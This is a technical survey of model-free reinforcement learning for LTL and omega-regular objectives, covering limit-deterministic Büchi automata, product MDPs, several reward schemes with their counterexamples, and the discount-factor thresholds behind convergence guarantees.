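# Convergence without finite-sample bounds in model-free reinforcement learning for omega-regular objectives

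## Temporal specifications, automata and the learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. It acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and over time it shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Someone has to write that reward, and if it misses part of the designer's intent, the agent can learn behaviour nobody wanted. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have therefore tried having the designer write a logical formula for how the system should behave over time, then translating that formula mechanically into a reward.

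*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that most papers in the area follow. The method is to translate the formula into a finite automaton that recognises the runs satisfying it, run the automaton alongside the environment, attach rewards to the combined steps, and apply an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. Several versions of this method have been proved to yield an optimal policy, but only in the limit, when a discount factor is close enough to one and the agent has unlimited experience. How close the discount factor must be and how much experience learning takes both depend on facts about the environment that the agent does not have.

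### Environments and policies

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. Each state also has labels for simple facts that hold there, such as "goal" or "trap". The agent knows the states and actions and can read the labels, but it does not know the probabilities. Alur and colleagues model its access as a simulator with one function that returns the system to the start state and another that takes an action and samples a next state. The simulator may be the physical robot itself. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, assume even less, because their agent does not know which transitions have non-zero probability.

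A robot stands on a ledge labeled a, where it can wait or jump. If it waits, it stays on the ledge with probability 1 − p and falls into a pit with probability p. If it jumps, it lands in a shelter with probability 0.8 and in the pit with probability 0.2. The shelter is labeled b, the pit has no label, and the robot cannot leave either one.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may randomise and may depend on the whole history; a policy that depends only on the current state is positional. Once the policy is fixed, every measurable set of infinite runs has a probability. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run meets the specification. An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability of any policy, and an ε-optimal policy comes within ε of it.

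### Formulas about infinite runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify systems for verification, builds formulas from labels, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and a few operators on time. X means "at the next step", and "g U h" means that h eventually becomes true and g stays true until then. The two operators used most, F ("eventually") and G ("always"), are defined from these. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write three standard control exercises in LTL. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G up ("eventually always up"). Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical combined requirement,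 (F G goal) and (G not trap), which means eventually staying at the goal and never entering the trap.

Such formulas concern infinite runs. A run satisfies F goal once it reaches the goal, but a run that has not reached it yet may still do so, however long it has lasted. A run violates G not trap once it visits the trap, but no finite stretch without a visit guarantees that the formula holds. No finite run decides F G goal either way, since a robot at the goal may leave and a robot elsewhere may arrive and stay. Yang and colleagues distinguish these formulas from finitary ones, for which some fixed horizon H exists such that the first H steps always decide whether the formula holds. For example, "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, with H equal to two.

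The ledge example shows that a finite run can be misleading. Suppose the specification is (F G a) or (F G b), "eventually always a, or eventually always b", and the probability p of falling at each step of waiting is 0.0001. A robot that waits for a thousand steps sees only the label a with probability about 0.90, but a policy of waiting forever has satisfaction probability zero, because the robot eventually falls with probability one. If p is exactly zero, the same policy has satisfaction probability one. Jumping immediately has satisfaction probability 0.8 in both cases, so it is the best policy for every positive p but worse than waiting forever when p = 0.

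The frequency of accepting steps does not matter either. Hahn and colleagues point out that a policy certain to produce an accepting step every ten steps is better than one that has a one-half probability of producing an accepting step every time and otherwise fails altogether. A learner that adds up accepting steps may choose the second policy.

An omega-regular objective is any condition on infinite sequences of labels that a finite automaton can check. LTL can express only some of these objectives. The theory that follows uses automata, so it covers all of them.

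### An automaton with one guess

An automaton for infinite runs reads the labels step by step and changes state as it goes. Under the Büchi condition, the simplest way to define success, some of its transitions count as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. (Some authors mark states instead of transitions, which makes no difference here.)

Ideally the automaton would be deterministic, with a single possible move for every label set. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some omega-regular properties, such as "eventually always a". If one could, it would have to take an accepting transition after reading a for enough consecutive steps. After one step without a, it would have to take another accepting transition once a had again held for long enough. Repeating this forever produces a run with infinitely many accepting transitions in which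 a fails infinitely often, so the automaton accepts a run it should reject.

A small dose of choice repairs this. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has two parts. In the form that Bozkurt and colleagues use, both parts are deterministic when they read labels. The first part also has silent moves, written ε, which read nothing and jump into the second part. The second part has no silent moves and no way back, and it contains all the accepting transitions. For "eventually always a, or eventually always b" four states suffice:

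| Automaton state | On reading the current labels | Silent moves |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (first part) | stays in q0, whatever the labels | ε1 to q1, ε2 to q2 |
| q1 (second part) | if a holds, stays in q1 (accepting); otherwise goes to "dead" | none |
| q2 (second part) | if b holds, stays in q2 (accepting); otherwise goes to "dead" | none |
| dead (second part) | stays there | none |

Taking the move ε1 means guessing that a will hold from now on, and taking ε2 means guessing the same of b. The second part then checks the guess, and a run that violates it even once is rejected. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, build such automata directly from any LTL formula in the same way. The nondeterministic part guesses which of the formula's "always" clauses will eventually hold forever, and the deterministic part verifies the guess.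 *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) still defines its automata with this kind of silent move.

### The product MDP

The product MDP is the environment and the automaton running together. Each of its states pairs an environment state with an automaton state, which gives twelve states for the ledge. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment moves according to its own unknown probabilities and the automaton reads the labels of the state the agent is leaving. Each silent move becomes an additional action that changes the automaton's state with certainty and leaves the environment unchanged. The agent therefore makes the guess, and must learn when to make it. None of this needs a model, because one can sample the product on the fly by updating the environment and automaton states separately and pairing the results,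 as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*.

When p is above zero, the best plan from the ledge in the product is to jump while the automaton is still in q0 and play ε2 after reaching the shelter. This plan succeeds with probability 0.8. Playing ε2 before jumping fails because the automaton reads the ledge's label, which does not contain b, and moves to "dead". The agent cannot undo a wrong guess within an episode (the experience between two resets), but it can guess differently in the next one.

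Long-run success depends on which states and transitions the agent keeps revisiting. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in them, such that these actions never lead outside the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. A policy can stay inside an end component forever and, with probability one, keep revisiting all its states and transitions. The component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition.

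With probability one, a run eventually stays in one of these sets. Because the product is finite, an infinite run takes some state-action pairs infinitely often. With probability one, an action taken infinitely often produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often, so no outcome of these pairs leads outside the set they form. The set is also connected, because the run keeps returning to each pair, so it is an end component. The run meets the Büchi condition exactly when that component contains an accepting transition. The probability of satisfying the condition therefore equals the probability of eventually staying in an accepting end component. A policy maximises this probability by reaching such a component with the highest possible probability and then repeatedly visiting all of it.

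When p is positive, the ledge example has one accepting end component, the shelter paired with q2. When p is zero, it has a second, the ledge paired with q1 under the action "wait". Changing p between zero and a value too small to detect in any practical number of trials therefore adds or removes an end component. Someone who knows the transition probabilities can list the end components by graph search and compute the best policy in polynomial time, but an agent cannot make this list without knowing which transitions are possible.

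### Which automata preserve the optimum

For any single policy, the probability of success in the product can be lower than the true probability of satisfying the specification, but never higher. For example, a robot that jumps to the shelter and never takes ε2 satisfies "eventually always b", yet the automaton stays in q0 and the run fails in the product. The two probabilities need only have the same maximum over all policies.

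*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) defines an automaton as good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification in the environment. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) explains this as the automaton's choices never stopping the player from maximising the chance of an accepting run. Hahn and colleagues give an example without this property, a Büchi automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each letter before it arrives. On a fair random sequence, the true satisfaction probability is one, but the probability of making the infinitely many correct guesses the automaton needs is zero.

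The usual LDBA constructions are good for MDPs because their guess concerns the run's long-term behavior and can be delayed until the run provides the evidence for it. In the robot example, the automaton can stay in q0 until the robot reaches the shelter without lowering the probability of satisfying the specification. An optimal positional policy on the product then yields an optimal policy for the original specification, with the automaton's current state as its memory. The controller runs the automaton alongside the robot and looks up the action for the current pair of robot and automaton states.

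This is the most secure step in the recipe, because the equality is exact and holds for any transition probabilities. However, it makes the learning problem larger. In the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues, an automaton with four states gave a product of 80 states, and a more elaborate specification for a robot that looks after a baby needed 47 automaton states and a product of 940. Some LDBA constructions also allow a very large number of possible guesses. Hahn and colleagues argue that this hardly affects a verification tool working backwards from a known model, but can badly affect a learner that has to try the guesses forwards.

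### Q-learning without a model

With the product in place, the agent needs a learning algorithm, and most of this literature uses Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every product state s and action a. The number estimates the discounted return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, where a reward i steps in the future counts with weight γ^i for a discount factor γ below one. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′, it changes a single entry:

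Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size between zero and one. The new entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh estimate computed from the observed step. If the old entry is 0.50, the fresh estimate is 0.80 and α = 0.1, the entry moves to 0.53. The resulting policy takes the action with the largest entry in each state. During training the agent must also try other actions, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning sets conditions on how often it tries them and how α shrinks.

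The update uses no transition probabilities, so the method is model-free, meaning that the agent derives its policy without estimating the probabilities of the MDP. A model-based method estimates them first and then solves the estimated MDP. Bozkurt and colleagues prefer the model-free approach because storing a model takes a great deal of memory in large systems. However, a model-free agent has no transition graph to search for end components, so it can learn about them only through the reward.

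### Two kinds of guarantee

Alur and colleagues define two things one might prove about a learning algorithm. The first is convergence in the limit: for any environment and specification in a given class, the values of the successive policies approach the optimal value with probability one. The second is the PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". Here the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and a bound fixed in advance says how much experience is enough. Written in parallel, with the sizes of the state and action sets and of the specification held fixed, they look like this:

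- Asymptotic guarantee: for all ε and δ, and **for every environment, there is a number** N such that after N or more steps the learned policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Finite-sample guarantee: for all ε and δ, **there is a number** N such that, **for every environment**, the policy learned from N steps is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

Convergence with probability one implies the first line, which is slightly weaker. The second line follows Yang and colleagues, while Alur and colleagues bound the number of iterations at which the current policy is not ε-optimal. In both versions, the bound may depend on ε, δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the specification, but not on the transition probabilities. An algorithm is efficient if its bound grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

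The two guarantees differ only in the order of the two phrases in bold. Under the asymptotic guarantee, N may depend on the environment. It is far larger for the ledge with p = 0.0001 than for the ledge with p = 0.1, and the agent cannot tell which N applies. Under the finite-sample guarantee, the same N must work for every value of p, including zero. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm achieves this for a formula that is not finitary.

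For ordinary discounted rewards with a fixed discount factor, there are algorithms with convergence guarantees and algorithms with finite-sample guarantees. Alur and colleagues cite Q-learning for convergence and other published algorithms for efficient PAC bounds. The loss of the finite-sample guarantee therefore comes from using a discounted reward in place of the Büchi condition.

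## How a Büchi condition is turned into rewards

The agent receives its reward one step at a time, but the Büchi condition concerns what happens infinitely often. In early papers, the agent received a reward at every accepting step, with a discount factor close to one so that the distant future counted. This can lead the agent to a policy that may fail the specification even when another policy satisfies it with certainty. Later schemes count accepting steps differently. As their parameters approach one, the value of a run approaches one if it has infinitely many accepting steps, even if they are far apart, and zero otherwise.

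### Rewards from Rabin pairs

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) starts from a deterministic Rabin automaton, in which the current state and input determine the next state. Such automata can still express every omega-regular objective, but their acceptance condition is more complicated than Büchi's. It is a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of state sets, G for good and B for bad. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often.

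Each pair gets its own reward function, which is positive in the states of Gᵢ, negative in the states of Bᵢ and zero elsewhere. The learner runs once per pair and returns a policy each time. A graph search on the Markov chain that each policy produces then shows whether the policy satisfies the specification with probability one. Sadigh and colleagues claimed a theorem that if some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, then for at least one pair, any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward finds such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to one and the penalty is large enough. They conjectured that when no policy satisfies the specification with probability one, suitable weights would still give the highest satisfaction probability.

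The two case studies were a robot patrolling a 5 × 5 grid and a traffic network with two junctions, whose product MDP had 11,840 states. Both specifications gave automata with a single Rabin pair, so the problems that arise with several pairs could not appear in either study.

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a grid of four cells. A robot starts in one corner. In every cell it can rest, which keeps it in place, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The start's neighbour in its row is labelled g0, its neighbour in its column g1, and the diagonally opposite cell b. The specification is ((F G g0) or (F G g1)) and (G not b). A robot that goes once and then rests forever satisfies it with certainty, because it stays in a cell labelled g0 or g1 and never enters b.

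The Rabin automaton has one pair for g0 and one for g1, and the learner works with one pair at a time. Under the pair for g0, resting in the g1 cell earns no positive reward. The best policy therefore moves on from that cell and risks entering the b cell. Let x be the probability that this policy ends up resting in the g0 cell. The first move gets there with probability p. Otherwise the robot is in the g1 cell, from which it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the b cell with probability p. This gives

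x = p + (1 − p)² · x, so x = 1/(2 − p).

The same reasoning for the other pair gives y = (1 − p) + p² · y, so y = 1/(1 + p). Both values are below one whenever 0 < p < 1, and both are 2/3 at p = 1/2. Neither learned policy satisfies the specification with certainty, although a very simple policy does. A larger penalty or a discount factor closer to one does not help, because the learner has to commit to a pair before observing where the robot lands.

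The second counterexample of Hahn and colleagues needs only one pair, with the bad set B empty, so the automaton is in effect a deterministic Büchi automaton. The specification is (G not b) and (G F g), meaning that b never occurs and g occurs infinitely often. From the start, one action guarantees success, while another leads to one cell with probability p and to a different cell with probability 1 − p. If only accepting transitions give a reward, and all give the same positive amount, then for p above one half the policy with the highest average reward per step takes the gamble, which does not guarantee success. This happens because the average depends on how often accepting steps occur, whereas the specification requires only that they keep occurring forever. Because B is empty, there is no penalty to adjust. Moving the discount factor closer to one does not help either, since policies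 that maximise the discounted reward then also maximise the average.

### Why Rabin automata need more memory

The first counterexample did not rule out that another reward on the same automaton could work. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that in general none can if the reward depends only on the automaton's current transition and some fixed parameters. Their proof uses the fact that, under both discounted and average rewards, a random mixture of two optimal positional policies is itself optimal.

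One of their automata shows why this property causes trouble. It checks "eventually always a, or eventually always b" on sequences with exactly one of the two labels at each step. Its two states record which label it read last, and a run succeeds if it eventually stays in one state. Suppose the environment lets the agent choose the next label freely. Always choosing a and always choosing b both satisfy the specification, so a correct reward must make both policies optimal. Then a policy that tosses a coin between a and b at every step is optimal as well. But this policy switches forever with probability one, so its satisfaction probability is zero. No parameter setting can avoid the problem, because the argument does not depend on the parameters.

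More memory avoids this problem. In the LDBA for the ledge, the states q1 and q2 record which of the two promises the agent has made, and an agent that chooses actions at random after making one soon reaches "dead". In the four-cell grid, the agent can wait until it lands next to the start before taking a silent move, so it never has to choose a label in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) similarly shows that, for long-run average reward, rewards without memory cannot preserve the optimum in general, but rewards with finite memory can.

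The impossibility result does not apply to Rabin automata with a single pair, because the union of two accepting loops is always accepting, and likewise for rejecting loops. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives a discounted reward for this case when the agent plays against an opponent. For general specifications, most of the later work uses LDBAs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses one, on the grounds that Rabin automata and ordinary Büchi automata both cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

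### Plain rewards on an LDBA

Changing the automaton does not remove the problem in the second counterexample, which already had a Büchi condition. The first reward built on an LDBA shows this. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the automaton with several accepting sets, all of which a successful run must visit infinitely often. Their scheme keeps a list of the sets the agent still has to visit, called the accepting frontier. As *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) states the rule, the agent receives a fixed positive reward for reaching a set on the list and zero at every other step. The scheme removes each set once the agent visits it and restores the full list when none remain, so the agent cannot collect rewards by returning to one easy set and neglecting the rest.

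Bozkurt and colleagues object that, when the product has non-accepting components, this algorithm may not converge to a policy that satisfies the specification with probability one, even if such a policy exists. They give no example, but the second counterexample suggests how this can happen. With only one accepting set, the list never changes and every visit to that set earns a reward. If the learner uses a single ordinary discount factor, it again counts accepting steps, and it can prefer a policy that risks violating the specification to one that is certain to satisfy it, because the risky policy reaches accepting steps more often.

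Later papers, including *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) and *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019), kept the frontier. The second presents it as a way to maximise the satisfaction probability. The frontier is memory that the pair of environment state and automaton state does not contain, so the same pair can earn a reward at one time and not at another. *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) puts this memory into the automaton, which then records earlier visits to accepting sets. The paper shows that this method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is sufficiently close to one.

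### A sink behind every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues dealt with the counting problem in the 2018 paper that contained the counterexamples. They add a sink to the product, a state that the agent cannot leave. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ, where ζ is just below one. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the sink and no reward otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a policy is its probability of reaching the sink. The designer can add the sink without knowing the environment's probabilities, because it requires only a biased coin toss at each accepting transition.

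A run that keeps taking accepting transitions tosses the coin each time, so it reaches the sink with probability one, whether those transitions come at every step or every thousandth step. A run that stops taking them may never reach the sink. The reward can be misleading only when a run takes some accepting transitions and then fails the Büchi condition. The size of this effect can be calculated exactly.

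Under a fixed positional policy, the product is a finite Markov chain whose run settles in an end component with probability one. Let a be the probability that this component is accepting, which is the policy's satisfaction probability in the product, and let v(ζ) be the policy's probability of reaching the sink. It helps to imagine the run continuing through the original product, with a coin toss at each accepting transition to decide whether it would have gone to the sink.

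- If the run settles in an accepting component, it tosses the coin infinitely often and the sink catches it with probability one. These runs contribute exactly a to v(ζ).
- If the run settles in a rejecting component after k accepting transitions, it tosses the coin k times and never again. It escapes every time with probability ζᵏ, so the sink catches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ.

Each toss sends the run to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, so the chance that at least one of k tosses does so is at most k times as large: 1 − ζᵏ ≤ k(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles. Averaging over k gives

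a ≤ v(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.

The surrogate value therefore never falls below the satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)f. The number f is finite because a finite Markov chain takes a finite number of steps on average to reach a recurrent class. For a fixed policy, v(ζ) approaches a as ζ approaches one.

The ledge shows how large the excess can be. Suppose the robot guesses "always a" and waits forever, with a probability p = 0.0001 of falling at each step. Every step of waiting is an accepting transition until the robot falls, so f = 1/p = 10,000, although the satisfaction probability is zero. The probability v of reaching the sink satisfies v = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − p)v, which gives

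v(ζ) = (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − p)).

At ζ = 0.99, the value of waiting is about 0.99. Jumping to the shelter and then guessing "always b" has value 0.8 for every ζ, so an agent that maximises the surrogate reward perfectly at ζ = 0.99 would wait and eventually fall. At ζ = 0.99999, the value of waiting is about 0.091, close to the bound of 0.1, so the agent would jump.

Hahn and colleagues conclude from the bound that every environment has a threshold for ζ above which any policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability one, this holds for any ζ between zero and one. A run that fails the specification takes only finitely many accepting transitions, so it has a positive chance of never reaching the sink. A policy can therefore reach the sink with probability one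 only if it satisfies the specification with probability one.

That last result is about exact values, and a learner has only estimates. Hahn and colleagues tested the effect of this on a model with 41 states and one decision, between two chains of states. The first chain consists of accepting transitions throughout but ends in a rejecting component. The second contains no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting component. Choosing the second chain has a value of one, and choosing the first has a lower value for every ζ. But if ζ = 0.5 and the first chain has, say, twenty accepting transitions, its value is 1 − 0.5²⁰, which is within a millionth of one. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, Q-learning gave the two choices equal estimates when ζ was small. The tool then chose between them at random, and the resulting policy had a satisfaction probability of 0.5. At larger values of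 ζ the estimates differed, and the satisfaction probability jumped to one. The estimate for the first chain reached the correct value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues raised a different objection to the sink. Without discounting, Q-learning can settle on wrong values. In the pit, for example, the robot stays where it is and receives nothing, so each update averages the old Q-value with itself. If that value starts at one, it remains at one. They therefore looked for a reward scheme that discounts at every step and whose values still converge to the satisfaction probability.

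Their scheme marks accepting states instead of accepting transitions and uses two discount factors, γ_B in accepting states and γ everywhere else. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and the others pay nothing. If W is the discounted return of a run from the current step onwards and W′ is its return from the next step onwards, then

- in an accepting state, W = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · W′;
- in any other state, W = γ · W′.

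The return always lies between zero and one. In an accepting state, it is a weighted average of one and the future return, so each accepting visit moves it a little towards one.

If γ were one, a run with k accepting visits would return 1 − γ_Bᵏ, and a run with infinitely many would return one. These are the probabilities of reaching the sink in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues, with γ_B in place of ζ. The two-discount scheme thus gives the agent the expected result of the random moves to the sink instead of sampling them, and slightly discounts all the other steps.

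That slight discount must be much weaker than the one in accepting states. Consider a loop of eleven steps, in which one accepting state is followed by ten others. A run around this loop satisfies the Büchi condition, so its value should be one. Its return from the accepting state satisfies W = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · γ¹⁰ · W, which gives W = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B · γ¹⁰). With γ_B = γ = 0.99 this is only about 0.096. As the two equal discount factors approach one together, it tends to 1/11, the frequency of accepting steps, which is the quantity that misled the agent in the second counterexample. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the value is about 0.91. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require γ_B to depend on γ in such a way that

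(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1, with γ_B also approaching one.

Setting 1 − γ_B equal to the square root of 1 − γ, for example, meets this requirement.

Under this condition, the expected return v(s) of any fixed positional policy from a state s converges to the policy's satisfaction probability P(s) from that state. The proof bounds v(s) from above and below.

**The lower bound.** Take first an accepting state s to which the run keeps returning forever. In both cases of the definition above, W is at least γ · W′, so the steps between two visits to s cost at most a factor γ each. Let n be the expected number of these steps, or one if that is larger. The average of γ raised to a random number of steps is at least γ raised to the average number (Jensen's inequality), so

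v(s) ≥ (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · γⁿ · v(s).

Solving for v(s) and using γⁿ ≥ 1 − n(1 − γ) gives

v(s) ≥ 1 / (1 + n · γ_B · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

The ratio in the denominator is the one that must tend to zero, so v(s) tends to one. Now take any starting state s. A successful run from s reaches one of these recurring accepting states after an expected number of steps m, and again each step costs at most a factor γ. If v_min is the lowest value among the recurring accepting states, then

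v(s) ≥ γᵐ · v_min · P(s).

**The upper bound.** A successful run has a return of at most one. A failing run eventually enters a component with no accepting states, where it earns nothing more. Let m′ be the expected number of steps before that happens. Even if every one of those steps were in an accepting state, the expected return of the failing runs would be at most 1 − γ_B^(m′). Hence

v(s) ≤ P(s) + (1 − γ_B^(m′)) · (1 − P(s)).

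As γ and γ_B approach one, γᵐ and v_min tend to one and 1 − γ_B^(m′) tends to zero. Both bounds then tend to P(s), so v(s) does too. There are finitely many positional policies, so a threshold for γ exists here too.

The excess in the upper bound has the same cause as in the sink scheme, since 1 − γ_B^(m′) is at most (1 − γ_B) · m′ whenever m′ is at least one. In both schemes, accepting steps taken on the way to failure inflate the value of a bad policy. The two-discount scheme can also undervalue a good policy, because γ shrinks the return while the agent travels to an accepting component and between accepting visits inside it. On the ledge, jumping and then guessing "always b" takes two steps to reach an accepting state that the agent never leaves, so the surrogate value is 0.8 · γ² instead of 0.8.

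Bozkurt and colleagues call n, m and m′ constants. They do not change with γ, which is enough for a proof about a limit, but they depend on the policy and on the environment's transition probabilities. For waiting on the ledge, m′ is about 10,000 when p = 0.0001 and about 10 when p = 0.1. A user who does not know p cannot use these bounds to work out how far the surrogate value is from the satisfaction probability for a given γ and γ_B.

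### Late rewards and the biased discount

The sink makes rewards rare in practice. The agent is rewarded only when it reaches the sink, and even a perfect policy needs 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average to get there. That is 100 transitions at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999, so raising ζ makes the surrogate value more accurate but the reward rarer. In the two-chain experiment, an 80-step episode contains at most 80 accepting transitions, so at ζ = 0.9999 the probability that it ends in a reward is below one per cent.

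Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the sink but give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not it leads to the sink. A policy's value is now its expected total reward, still without discounting. This total is finite because the sink eventually stops any run that keeps taking accepting transitions.

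The new reward ranks all policies exactly as the old one did. A run enters the sink at most once, so the probability of reaching it equals the expected number of entries. The only way in is through an accepting transition, and each one leads there with probability 1 − ζ. Therefore

probability of reaching the sink = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

The two values differ only by a factor that is the same for every policy, so at every ζ the two rewards have the same optimal policies, and any threshold for the old reward is also a threshold for the new one. The new total lies between zero and 1/(1 − ζ), and it reaches the upper bound exactly when the policy satisfies the Büchi condition with probability one. With the new reward, the agent receives a reward at its first accepting transition instead of at about the hundredth or the ten-thousandth.

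A run that has taken i accepting transitions is still outside the sink with probability ζⁱ, so one can remove the sink and give a reward of ζⁱ for the next accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues call this reward ζ-biased. The discount applies only at transitions that earn a reward. In Q-learning, the fresh estimate is 1 + ζ · max Q(s′, a′) after an accepting transition and max Q(s′, a′) after any other.

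The table compares the four rewards on a run that takes exactly k accepting steps. The entries for the schemes with a sink are averages over the coin tosses.

| Scheme | At an accepting step | At any other step | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | run ends with probability 1 − ζ and pays 1 if it does | no discount | 1 − ζᵏ |
| Two discounts | pays 1 − γ_B, then discounts by γ_B | discounts by γ | at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ |
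| Sink with a reward at each accepting step | pays 1; run ends with probability 1 − ζ | no discount | (1 − ζᵏ)/(1 − ζ) |
| Biased discount | pays 1, then discounts by ζ | no discount | (1 − ζᵏ)/(1 − ζ) |

Apart from the scaling factor 1 − ζ, the biased discount is the two-discount scheme with γ set to one. Hahn and colleagues consider this an improvement because the user chooses one parameter instead of two that depend on each other. Setting γ to one also removes the underestimate, since long gaps between accepting steps no longer reduce the value of a successful run. The overestimate is unchanged, because waiting on the ledge still collects about 10,000 accepting steps before the fall. *Mungojerrie* (2021), a software tool for learning omega-regular objectives, lets the user choose among several published reward schemes. According to its documentation, one of them, apparently the Rabin rewards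 of Sadigh and colleagues, may produce sub-optimal strategies.

Setting γ to one also brings back the problem that led Bozkurt and colleagues to discount every step. Under the biased discount, the update in the pit again averages an entry with itself, so a wrong starting value never changes, whereas any γ below one shrinks it towards zero. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) drops discounting and maximises a long-run average instead. For a learner that does discount, the choice between the schemes depends partly on what the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires.

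## The discount threshold and what it depends on

In each scheme, any single policy's surrogate value approaches its satisfaction probability as the parameters approach one. But a learner has to choose between policies at one fixed parameter setting, so the best policy must have the highest surrogate value at that setting. The convergence theorems guarantee this when the parameters are above some value below one, called the discount threshold. The threshold depends on how much better the best policy is than the next best, and on how long a failing policy can keep taking accepting transitions before it fails. In the two-discount scheme, it also depends on how rarely a successful policy takes accepting transitions.

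### Why a threshold exists

A product with |S| states and at most |A| actions in each has at most |A|^|S| positional policies. Because there are finitely many, the best non-optimal one falls short of the optimal satisfaction probability by a positive amount, called the satisfaction gap δ. Randomised policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum without reaching it, but the proof can ignore them because some positional policy is always among the best.

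Hahn and colleagues combine this gap with the bound a ≤ v(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f from the previous section, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles. Let f_max be the largest f of any positional policy from any state, and choose ζ so that (1 − ζ) · f_max is less than δ. Write a* and v*(ζ) for the satisfaction probability and surrogate value of an optimal policy. Then every positional policy that is not optimal satisfies

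v(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f_max < a + δ ≤ a* ≤ v*(ζ).

Such a policy has a lower surrogate value than the optimal one, so any ζ above 1 − δ/f_max is high enough. For the guarantee to hold from every state, δ must be the smallest gap across all states. If all policies are equally good, there is no gap and the guarantee holds trivially.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two discount factors. Their surrogate value can lie above or below the satisfaction probability, so each policy's error must be less than half the gap between policies. They define this gap, d_min, as the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies from the same state. Since there are finitely many policies and each one's value converges, some γ′ exists above which every value lies within d_min/2 of the correct probability. A policy that is not optimal then has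 a value more than d_min/2 below the best satisfaction probability, while the optimal policy's value is less than d_min/2 below it. This condition is stricter than necessary, because only the gap between the best policy and the others matters. If the satisfaction probabilities of two poor policies differ by a billionth, d_min is at most a billionth, even though the best policy is no harder to identify.

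Neither proof produces a number. For the two-discount scheme, adding up the errors in the previous section's bounds gives a sufficient condition:

(1 − γ_B) · m′ + n · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) + m · (1 − γ) < δ.

As before, m′ is the expected number of steps before a run fails, here under the worst policy. For the optimal policy, m is the number of steps before accepting visits begin to recur, and n is the number of steps between them. The term with m′ limits how much the scheme can overvalue a bad policy, and the terms with m and n limit how much it can undervalue the optimal one.

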